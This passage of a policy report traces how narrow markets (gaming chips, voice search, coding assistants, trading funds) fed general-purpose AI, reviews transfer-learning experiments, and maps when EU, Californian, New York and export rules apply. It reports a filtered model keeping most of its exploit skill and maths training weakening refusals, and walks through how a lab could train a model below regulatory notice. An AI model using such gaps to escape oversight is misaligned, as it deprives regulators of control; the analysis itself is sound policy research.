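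This shows a general method spreading into particular subjects, which is closer to reverse flow than to a spillover from a narrow market. Klinger and colleagues also compared 451 regions, which is more relevant here. Regions with both related research and related companies before 2012 later specialised more in deep learning. Related research alone had no clear effect once they accounted for the combination.

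Nearby companies may therefore have helped researchers. But the most closely related companies worked in data analytics, AI and software, so the result is little evidence about games or voice search. The statistical model also explained only about 16% of the variation between regions. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that local skills, finance or government policy might account for the pattern.

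Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used a better method to isolate cause and effect in *The De-democratization of AI*. They treated AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that affects one group but not a similar one. Few researchers had expected neural networks trained on graphics chips to do so well. The win changed AI research far more than other areas of computer science, so those areas could serve as a comparison group.

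Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI and 47 were about other subjects, such as mobile computing. For each AI conference, they found a weighted mix of non-AI conferences that had followed a similar trend before 2012. They used that mix to predict how many papers there would have been without the win, and compared the prediction with the actual number. The table shows the average difference per conference per year.

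| Group with at least one author on the paper | Change in papers |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51 to 200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | −6 |

Large technology companies averaged only 23 papers per conference per year across the whole dataset, so an extra 44 is a large increase. The effect was small at first and grew to about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Most of the growth in company papers came from work with universities, especially the top 50. Large companies outside technology showed no clear change.

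Two checks supported the results. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they treated software engineering conferences as if they had experienced the shock, or when they moved the date of the shock to 2009, even though Raina and colleagues published their work on graphics chips that year. But when Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the increase for large technology companies fell by half, to 22.

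Ahmed and Wahed attribute the change partly to unequal access to computing power. Gaming cards had let three people at a university beat everyone else, but within a few years the most ambitious experiments needed far more chips than most universities could afford. This explanation is plausible, but the win also attracted money and talent, and their study can't fully separate those effects from the effect of computing power. Some researchers probably also switched to AI from other subjects. If so, the win reduced the number of papers at the comparison conferences, and the estimates may be too high.

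The study also starts too late to trace spillovers. It measures what happened after gaming chips had proved useful for AI, and it can't show how much later the breakthrough would have come without gamers. It also counts papers, which are an imperfect guide to what AI systems can do.

### Who invented the methods in current models

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced methods back from the ten language models trained with the most compute, among those with public documentation in June 2023. The researchers listed the innovations behind the models, found the earliest paper on each, and counted how many of the ten models used it. Google's innovations were the most widely used, followed by OpenAI's, which were used about a third as often, and then Meta's and DeepMind's.

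The ranking covers only companies, so it can't show what share of the methods came from universities. Crediting a paper to a company can also be misleading. Cottier and colleagues credit Google with layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, but Geoffrey Hinton, one of its three inventors, worked at both Google and the University of Toronto.

Knowing where researchers worked also isn't enough to establish a method's original purpose. Google's researchers tested several of the methods on translation, including the transformer and Adafactor, which saves memory during training. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) argues that the transformer's roots in translation give human translators a place in the history of generative AI. But academics also used translation as a test, so a translation experiment is weak evidence that commercial competition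 paid for a method.

More recent work mostly sorts AI research by who employed or funded the researchers. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) compares teams from companies, universities and both. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) sorts papers by their funding. Neither kind of sorting can distinguish a Google researcher trying to improve voice search from one trying to build general-purpose AI.

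*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) examines AI patenting in China, where companies file 70% of applications and research institutions file 22%. When research institutions filed more AI patents in a technical field, companies tended to file more in the same field over the next few years. Patents by individuals were not followed by a similar increase, so a general rise in AI patenting probably doesn't explain the pattern. Companies therefore seem to build on the institutions' research.

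Knowledge also spreads when workers change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used 460 million job records to follow AI workers between about 16,000 US companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI, and the gains were two to three times as large as those from hiring traditional IT staff. The benefit came mainly from workers whose previous employers had few layers of management and ran frequent experiments. The paper mentions ByteDance's recommendation teams as an example. This makes it more plausible that people who worked on a video feed could help a developer of general models. However, the study measures productivity, so it doesn't distinguish a shop that forecasts demand better from a laboratory that builds more capable general models.

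### A sample of markets chosen in advance

None of these studies starts with a list of narrow markets. To find out how often such markets contribute to general-purpose AI, researchers would need to choose a sample without knowing which markets had contributed. The industry classification that Lucking and colleagues used has 473 categories. Researchers could draw 100 of them at random, use documents from 1995 to record how much companies in each spent on research and how hard they competed, and then look for contributions to today's models through each of the five channels. They would have to search every market equally thoroughly, including garden tools as well as graphics cards.

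A sample of 100 markets would give a rough but useful estimate. If five of them had made an important contribution, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. A much smaller sample would be nearly useless. If researchers drew ten markets and found no important contributions, the true rate could still be as high as one in four.

However, a random sample could miss the most important market. A sample of 100 of the 473 industries has a 79% chance of omitting any particular one, including video games. That omission would matter a lot if contributions are as uneven as the second uses of drugs. Researchers would also need to work backwards from the chips, methods and software in current models, and record who paid for each one, including universities, and why. This would show how much the biggest contributions mattered, in addition to the random sample's estimate of how often narrow markets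 contribute.

Both would still miss anything that nobody wrote down, and internal reuse would be especially hard to find without company records. A count also would not show how much sooner general-purpose AI arrived as a result. Researchers would have to estimate that separately for each contribution, and the estimates would be as uncertain as the one for gaming cards.

Researchers could also start a second sample now, with markets such as smart glasses and household robots, and ask experts to predict which ones will contribute to general-purpose AI. Checking the predictions in ten or fifteen years would show whether experts can recognise these spillovers in advance.

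## Experiments on whether training for one task improves others

In most of the cases so far, narrow products contributed to general-purpose AI by supplying something used to build models, such as a chip, a method or a labelling workforce. There may also be a more direct route, in which a company trains a model to win customers in one line of work and the same model gets better at others. Researchers call this transfer, meaning that training a model on one task improves its performance on another. Researchers can't rerun the history of the games market, but they can test for transfer by training copies of one model on different material and comparing them.

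### How to measure transfer

Suppose a model answers 40% of maths questions and 50% of law questions correctly. After more training on maths alone, it answers 60% of the maths questions and 55% of the law questions correctly. Its maths score rose by half and its law score by a tenth, so law improved one-fifth as much as maths, proportionally. If the law score had dropped to 45% instead, the transfer would have been negative.

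Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, turned this comparison into an index:

transferability index = average relative gain on untrained tests ÷ average relative gain on maths tests × 100

The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had only been pre-trained, and trained copies of it on about 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and earning a reward whenever the final answer was right. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

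| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved at maths and other reasoning, but the copy trained by imitation lost more than half its score on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following simple instructions.

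The reinforcement-learning copy improved at other reasoning, but probably by less than its index of +79.6 suggests. That figure implies a gain nearly as large as in maths, but most of it comes from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that test the index drops to about 15. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same base model on the same benchmark, so the original 10.7 probably reflects how the test was set up more than an inability to plan. The other gains, of 15 points on graduate-level science questions, 11 on coding and 3 on medical questions, look more solid.

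### When specialising makes a model worse

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models. Most of those that did well at maths had not transferred their gains to other subjects, though models trained by reinforcement learning did better at this than those trained by imitation.

One of their examples suggests why. They asked the models to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then checked which tokens the base model would have ranked differently. For the reinforcement-learning copy, 14 tokens had shifted, and most of them suited the task. For the imitator, 158 had shifted, including many cases of "Wait" and "Alternatively", because it had carried over patterns from working through hard maths problems.

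Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model and with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been through post-training. Both learned from maths only. Their results on 14 tests outside maths were less encouraging:

| Model and training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 8 | 6 |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning | 4 | 10 |
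| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 10 |
| Gemma, supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 14 |

Reinforcement learning still did less damage than imitation, but it sometimes weakened other skills substantially. Qwen's score for using software tools fell from 30.9 to 22.7, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6 after training on the same problems. Maths training also made both models slightly worse at deciding when to refuse a harmful request. The models trained by imitation copied solutions from a Qwen model, which may be why imitation hurt Gemma more than Qwen.

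To see what the training had changed, Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy. Over 16 attempts at a question, the base model used an average of 3.24 strategies and the trained model used 2.66. On one coding question, the base model tried three approaches, while the trained model used the best-known of them, binary search, all 16 times. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever strategies worked on the training problems, which helps on other tasks that need those strategies and hurts on tasks that need one the training has suppressed.

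Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not tried in its own 16 attempts. Given 1,024 attempts per question, the base model solved 97.8% of one set of maths problems at least once, slightly more than the trained model's 96.6%. Training did raise this share on some tasks. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, it rose from 34% to 51%. Specialised training therefore seems mainly to make a model reliable at things that broad pre-training already lets it do occasionally. A voice assistant built from hand-written intents lacked that pre-training, so it would have had few abilities for specialised training to bring out.

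### Does code teach reasoning?

The best-known claim that training for one task improves others concerns computer code. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that Meta had not prioritised code when it trained Llama 2, because it expected few people to ask programming questions in WhatsApp. He said the company had been surprised to find, in the 18 months before the interview, that training on code made its models more rigorous and better at reasoning in many subjects, "even if people aren't asking coding questions". Meta trained Llama 3 on much more code.

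He gave no figures, but researchers had been reporting similar results for a while. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) summarises several earlier studies in which models trained on code beat text-only models at reasoning, even on questions written in ordinary language. The improvement might come from code's strict grammar, the way it breaks problems into parts, or the comments that often accompany it, but *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a systematic account of which of these features helps.

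Comparing finished models is weak evidence, since a model trained on more code usually differs in other ways too. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) instead varied the share of code, pre-training small models on nine mixtures of data with 25%, 35% or 45% code. For models with a billion weights, more code went with worse scores on two tests of everyday physical sense (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and better scores on a test of social reasoning (+0.51). With only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.51 could easily be chance, so the harm is better established than the benefit. Several effects also reversed in models of a different size. Since no mixture had less than 25% code, the experiment did not test the effect of going from no code to some, which may be where most of the benefit lies.

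How code is presented may also matter. In *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), researchers continued training Llama-3-8B on reconstructions of how programs were written, including the planning and corrections. The resulting model solved 37.2% of a set of programming problems, compared with 34.8% for a version trained on the finished programs, and it matched or slightly outperformed that version on general reasoning.

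Results from post-training are just as mixed. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 maths problems, Qwen's score on a maths competition was 46.2, up from 33.1 with maths alone. Its planning score rose from 66.1 to 72.1 and its science score from 47.3 to 49.7, but instruction following fell from 59.6 to 56.7. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on code improved coding but made maths worse, especially in a model that had not had post-training. Both findings could be true, because mixing a little code into maths training is different from training on code alone.

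The evidence therefore partly supports Zuckerberg's claim. Training on code seems to help with maths and planning when the code is mixed with other data, but there is little evidence that it makes a model better at every kind of task.

### Learning from games

Games suit this kind of training because a program can generate endless new levels and keep score automatically. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) redrew several families of games as grids of text characters and trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 100 of the games. They used the same method to train one version on 100 maths problems and another on 100 coding problems, then tested every version on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds.

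| Training | Reasoning problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Maths | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games beat training on maths by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. The interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs, and a second run might reverse such a small gap. The comparison also favours games, because a game can supply a new level every time, while the model would have seen each maths problem about 32 times over 100 updates of 32 problems each. The reasoning problems also included some games. On two harder tests, one of competition maths and one of software repair, the changes were too small to interpret.

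Other experiments also found that training on games can improve maths, but their results differ on how much else it improves. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on simple arcade games improved a model's performance by 12.3%, whereas imitating good play lowered it by 1.9%. Practice at Snake improved work with coordinates, and a game about rotating objects improved work with angles. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports an average gain of 8.2% in maths after training on a set of logic puzzles. Nearly all of the gain was on problems of medium difficulty, while performance on the easiest and hardest problems stayed the same or fell slightly. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, training a model on logic puzzles improved its maths but made its coding worse.

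A model rewarded only for winning a game can learn tricks that work only in that game. To prevent this, *Stratagem* (2026) adds a reward for abstract reasoning that might be useful outside the game, and reports substantial gains in maths, general reasoning and code. A game studio that wanted better computer opponents would have no reason to add such a reward.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved its model's scores on two text-only tests of knowledge and science. Training on driving video might likewise help a general model, although nobody has reported such a result.

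All these experiments test the effects of training data that researchers chose and no customer paid for. They can show that training on maths problems makes a model better at science, but not that competition would lead a company to buy maths problems it would not otherwise have bought. Showing that would require evidence from a market whose sellers already pay for this kind of training.

### What programmers' subscriptions buy

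Coding assistants are the clearest current example. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and both companies compete with Google, the code editor Cursor, and Chinese developers. The race is close. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents using the command line, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%.

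Part of the revenue goes to training environments. Each environment consists of a working copy of some software, a request for a change, and hidden tests that check the result. Surge AI, the labelling company that supplied data for OpenAI's WebGPT, now employs experts to write them. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), Surge AI researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 of these environments by reinforcement learning alone.

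The reward is the share of requested checks that pass, so a model that passes 3 of 12 scores 0.25. In tasks that change an existing program, breaking anything that used to work reduces the score to zero. Partial credit matters because the model learns from differences in score among eight attempts at the same task, and it learns nothing if all eight score the same. If only complete success counted and a model had a 5% chance of it, all eight attempts would fail about 66% of the time.

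The trained model improved on all six coding benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in existing software) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (adding features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (building whole systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

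SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so its 20-point gain means four more successes. But the tasks can take an agent many hours, longer than anything in the training. The researchers read pairs of attempts and found that the original model had often done most of the job, then forgotten a requirement or tested only the cases it had thought of. The trained model checked its work against the whole request. They concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work" more than any new facts about programming, a habit that could be useful elsewhere. Surge AI sells such tasks, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it ran no tests outside coding.

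Customers also supply data by using the product. In 2025 Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model every few hours based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The same year, Anthropic began training on the coding sessions of individual subscribers who allow it. A programmer who rejects a change and explains why is in effect grading the model's output. Few other kinds of work give AI developers so much feedback so easily, because the customer usually finds out within minutes whether a program runs.

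### From coding to other work

Skills don't always carry over, even within programming. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that practice at writing short scripts barely helped a model fix problems in large software projects. Practice at writing documentation for such projects helped more, presumably because the model had to find its way around the project's code. Longer and more complex training tasks also transferred better, so training assistants to work for hours may produce more transfer than building the older autocomplete products did.

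There is less evidence outside programming, and the results are mixed. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 software tasks. After this stage, its scores on two tests of coding agents rose by 1.4 and 2.2 points, while its scores fell by 0.2 points in competition maths and 0.5 in instruction-following. The model already scored 96% on instruction-following, so it had little room to improve there, but at least in this run, better coding brought no visible gain in either area and did no real harm.

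*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested coding agents in simulated businesses, where they had to produce the right outcome in the company's systems. The agents had some useful strengths but did not handle complex business processes reliably. They had more difficulty working out how an unfamiliar business operates than writing code.

Surge AI's earlier work suggests transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to programming. Mehta and colleagues mention a model they trained on long office tasks with no programming. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. If both kinds of work depend on keeping track of a long list of requirements, training on either could help with the other. A company would then need customers with long tasks whose results it can check, but those tasks would not have to be coding.

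There is stronger evidence that software built for coding assistants is useful for other work than that training models on coding improves them at other tasks. In September 2025 Anthropic renamed the toolkit behind Claude Code the Claude Agent SDK, because its own staff were using it for research, note-taking and making videos. This reuse shows that the same tools can support other kinds of work, but the model may have been able to do that work without extra training on coding.

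### Is coding a narrow market?

A coding assistant is a narrow product because it does one kind of job. But the main sellers of coding assistants are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The model inside the assistant is usually the same one that answers questions about medicine and law. When Anthropic improves Claude to win programmers from OpenAI, it is therefore improving a general-purpose model directly, which is a spillover only in a loose sense.

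Cursor is closer to a typical narrow firm. It started by selling access to other companies' models inside its own editor, and the spillover was financial because much of what programmers paid Cursor went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Coding is also useful in many jobs outside software development, whereas the skill developed for voice assistants had few other uses. Most office work now goes through software, so a model that can write a short program can reconcile accounts, clean up a spreadsheet or search ten thousand contracts. It can also help its developer build the next model.

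Developers know this, which makes coding very different from gaming cards. In Bresnahan's terms, k is close to 1, meaning the firm that pays for the training expects to use it again and keep most of the benefit. Developers would therefore have done some of this spending even without programmers to sell to. Llama 3 is good evidence for this, because Meta trained it heavily on code while doubting that people would ask its assistant many coding questions. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had instead worried that a rival would make better progress on reasoning and leave Meta's chatbot behind.

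Customers probably deserve more credit for the expensive parts: expert-written environments, feedback from real projects, and tasks that last for hours. Without them, agents that can work alone for a day might have arrived several months, or perhaps a year, later. No experiment has estimated that delay.

### Hacking skill that survived a filter

If training on one task does little to improve others, a model trained without the material that teaches a skill should largely lack that skill. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its K3 model. It was about to let anyone download the model and wanted to limit misuse.

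Constantin reports results from Moonshot's own test of whether models can exploit real flaws in software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the older K3. The released version therefore kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3. That improvement most likely came from training in coding, since a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program has many of the skills needed to exploit one.

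The filter looks more effective when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model could not solve doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The test also can't completely isolate transfer. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about attacks, and some material about attacks may have slipped past the filter. Training a model from scratch without any such material would be a cleaner experiment, but very expensive.

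Even so, a company that only wanted to sell a better coding assistant would probably have ended up with a model much better at breaking into computers. Moonshot probably could not have removed more of that ability without reducing the coding skill it was competing to sell.

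## Which of these routes existing rules can see

The main laws on advanced AI apply to general-purpose models and the companies that train them. A games company, a taxi service or a trading fund can therefore spend years building up chips, staff and methods before any of these laws applies to it. US export controls can apply earlier because they cover the chips themselves, but mainly when the chips are going to China and a few other countries.

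### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model probably counts if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines exclude models that pass this test but do only one kind of job, such as transcribing speech, so a narrow product stays outside these rules however much computing power was used to train it.

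The basic duties begin when a developer puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases the model under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so this duty can begin while a training run is being planned. The Commission can designate smaller models too, taking into account their abilities and how many people and businesses use them.

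These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

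### Where narrow ends and general begins

Wang and colleagues explain why lawmakers use numbers like these. Regulators can test a loan-scoring system on past loans whose outcomes are known. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its many uses, from children's stories to legal drafting, raise different concerns. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its training compute, which are easy to check but are a poor guide to harm. A compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot trained with little compute and apply to a harmless climate model trained with a lot.

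The climate model is less of a problem under the EU and Californian laws, because a model must also be general to be covered by either. But that makes the line between narrow and general more important, and several products described earlier fall close to it.

One is a driving model adapted from a general one, like Waymo's EMMA. Wang and colleagues would still treat it as general-purpose, because fine-tuning a model for one task leaves its broad internal representation in place. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a carmaker could add almost 10²⁴ without taking on those duties.

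Conversely, Meta's newer recommender is built much like a language model but is narrow under the EU definition because it only chooses posts. Wang and colleagues give an older example, BERT, which learned from raw text the same way general models do but does not write fluent text.

Robots may be the hardest case. A model that can fold laundry, load a dishwasher and stack shelves does a wide range of tasks, but it produces movements, and the Commission's rule of thumb covers models that produce text, speech, images or video. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a model as general-purpose, but a robot maker couldn't be sure in advance.

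Some bills mix predictive and generative AI. Wang and colleagues note that A6453-B, an early version of New York's law, defined AI by its predictions, recommendations and decisions, although the bill's provisions on the theft of model weights were clearly aimed at generative models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that are designed for general output, can be adapted to many tasks and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training such a model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025).

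Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

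The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so income from a narrow product counts. Suppose a trading fund manages $10 billion and charges 2% a year plus 20% of any gains. In a year with a 16% gain, it would earn $520 million, enough to put its AI laboratory in the large category. But the law would apply to the laboratory only if it also met the compute test.

The Legislature knew that these tests would leave some companies out. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes which companies to cover as still an open question in implementing the law. California is also preparing tougher rules. In September 2026, the governor ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations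 (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and his office announced the next steps in November.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53 and uses the same compute and revenue tests, but it applies only to large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

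### Chips bound for China

US export controls apply when someone ships a chip, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a chip with slower links that DeepSeek later used to train V3. Wang and colleagues describe a similar response to EU rules on genetically modified crops. The rules covered one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to altering plants with chemicals or radiation.

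In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped its test of link speed and made total processing performance the main measure. This is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. Google's first TPU performed 92 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, so it would score 736.

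Whether the control applies to a chip depends partly on the chip's market, and the rules are looser for gaming cards. A data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 can need a licence if it packs enough performance into a small area, but a chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres doesn't need one if it scores below 4,800. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090 scored about 5,300 and was covered, although NVIDIA could use a simpler procedure that begins with notifying the Commerce Department. NVIDIA instead made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored just under the limit.

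The policy loosened in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The controls apply to chips that cross a border, so an American company filling a data centre in the United States normally needs no licence.

### What developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a safety framework. Each framework sets out dangerous abilities to test for, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply if a model has them. The safeguards depend on what a model can do, so they also apply to a small model with a dangerous ability. Developers usually test during training and before release.

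A framework covers only the company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it. SB 53 gives frameworks some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to follow the ones they publish. In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

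### When each rule would first apply

The table shows when each rule would first apply to a company taking each route today. "Before" means while the company is buying or building the asset, "at" means while it is planning or running the training of a general model, and "after" means once the model is finished. "No" means the rule would probably never apply.

| Route | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) | US export controls | Developers' frameworks |
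|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming chips, used by a small laboratory | After | No | No | Before, for fast cards going to China | No |
| Chip built for voice search by a US technology company | At | At | At | No | At |
| Capacity bought for feeds | At | At | At | Before in China, no in the US | At |
| Trading firm turned developer, in China | After | No | No | Before | No |
| Driving and robotics systems | No | No | No | Before, for training chips going to China | No |
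| Coding products from a frontier developer | At | At | At | No | At |

*Gaming chips.* A gaming card that does 100 trillion useful operations a second would take about 32 years to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ operations. A small laboratory with 64 of them could reach it in six months, and the EU rules would cover its model on release. Reaching California's threshold in the same time would take about 64,000 cards. AlexNet would have been far below every threshold, since its two cards could have done at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in five and a half days, less than a sixty-thousandth of the EU's lower threshold.

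*Voice search and feeds.* These cells say "at" because a large company that uses its chips to train a frontier model will probably plan to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Earlier models from the same companies would often have fallen below the thresholds. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's higher threshold but well below California's. The chip purchases triggered no rules, because Google and Meta were equipping their own data centres. ByteDance would need a licence to import similar chips into China.

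*Driving and robotics.* Driving software does one job, so the AI laws above leave it to vehicle regulators, who check whether cars are safe. That is reasonable for road safety, but no regulator checks whether a car's chips or data could help train a general model. A robot model might qualify as general-purpose in the EU, for the reasons given earlier, so the "no" in that cell is the least certain in the table.

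*Coding products.* Coding assistants run on general models, so the rules apply directly. They would apply much less to a company that sells only a code editor. Such a company may use another developer's model without training anything, or fine-tune an open model with too little compute to trigger the EU duties. SB 53 is less clear about how to count compute when one company fine-tunes another's model, because its count includes the original training run.

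### A trading fund trains a model

Suppose a Chinese fund follows High-Flyer's path today and orders 10,000 chips as fast as High-Flyer's A100s for its trading business. US export controls require the supplier to apply for a licence, and the application identifies the chips, the buyer and the intended use. If the fund plans to use the chips for trading, officials will learn about a large cluster but nothing about a language model, because nobody has planned one.

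The fund gets its licence and spends a year predicting share prices. Its models are narrow, so no AI law in the table applies. It then sets up a laboratory and hires researchers, and still none of those laws applies.

Next, the laboratory plans a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is six times the product of those two numbers. The table below shows how long the cluster would need to reach that figure and the legal thresholds if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for a large job.

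| Operations | What it means | Time on 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU rule of thumb for a general-purpose model | 22 hours |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | The laboratory's planned model | 31 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 93 days |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | 2.5 years |

The laboratory starts training without notifying anyone. A month later it releases the model for anyone to download, including in Europe, and the EU's basic duties begin to apply. If the model's licence is open enough, the laboratory needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Commission could still decide to designate the model as a systemic risk, but its officials would probably have first heard of the model when it was released.

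The laboratory then uses reinforcement learning to turn the model into a better reasoner. If that takes another two months on the whole cluster, the total passes 10²⁵ and the laboratory must notify the Commission. If it finds a cheaper method, as DeepSeek often has, it may never have to. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply unless the company built a much bigger cluster, even if the fund's fees took it past the revenue test. There would be no safety framework unless the laboratory chose to write one. (China has its own rules, which require companies to register public chatbots.)

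An American fund could do all this without a licence, so the first rule to apply would be the EU's, when the model is released. A US executive order from October 2023 applied at an earlier stage, requiring companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It would not have covered this cluster anyway, because ten thousand A100s can do about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly 3% of that threshold.

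### Frontier models below the threshold

The fund's model falls outside the American laws because it is small, but some of the world's most capable models may fall outside them too. By Kaplan's count, most of the year's Claude models, including some frontier ones, fall below 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that count includes post-training, so California's broad way of counting would not bring those models under its law.

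Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. "Most" leaves room for some larger models, and a commenter on the same post guesses that the Fable models are among them. Anthropic's revenue also easily exceeds $500 million. But the duties to publish a report on release and to report incidents apply to frontier models, so a smaller Claude model could fall outside them even though Anthropic is covered.

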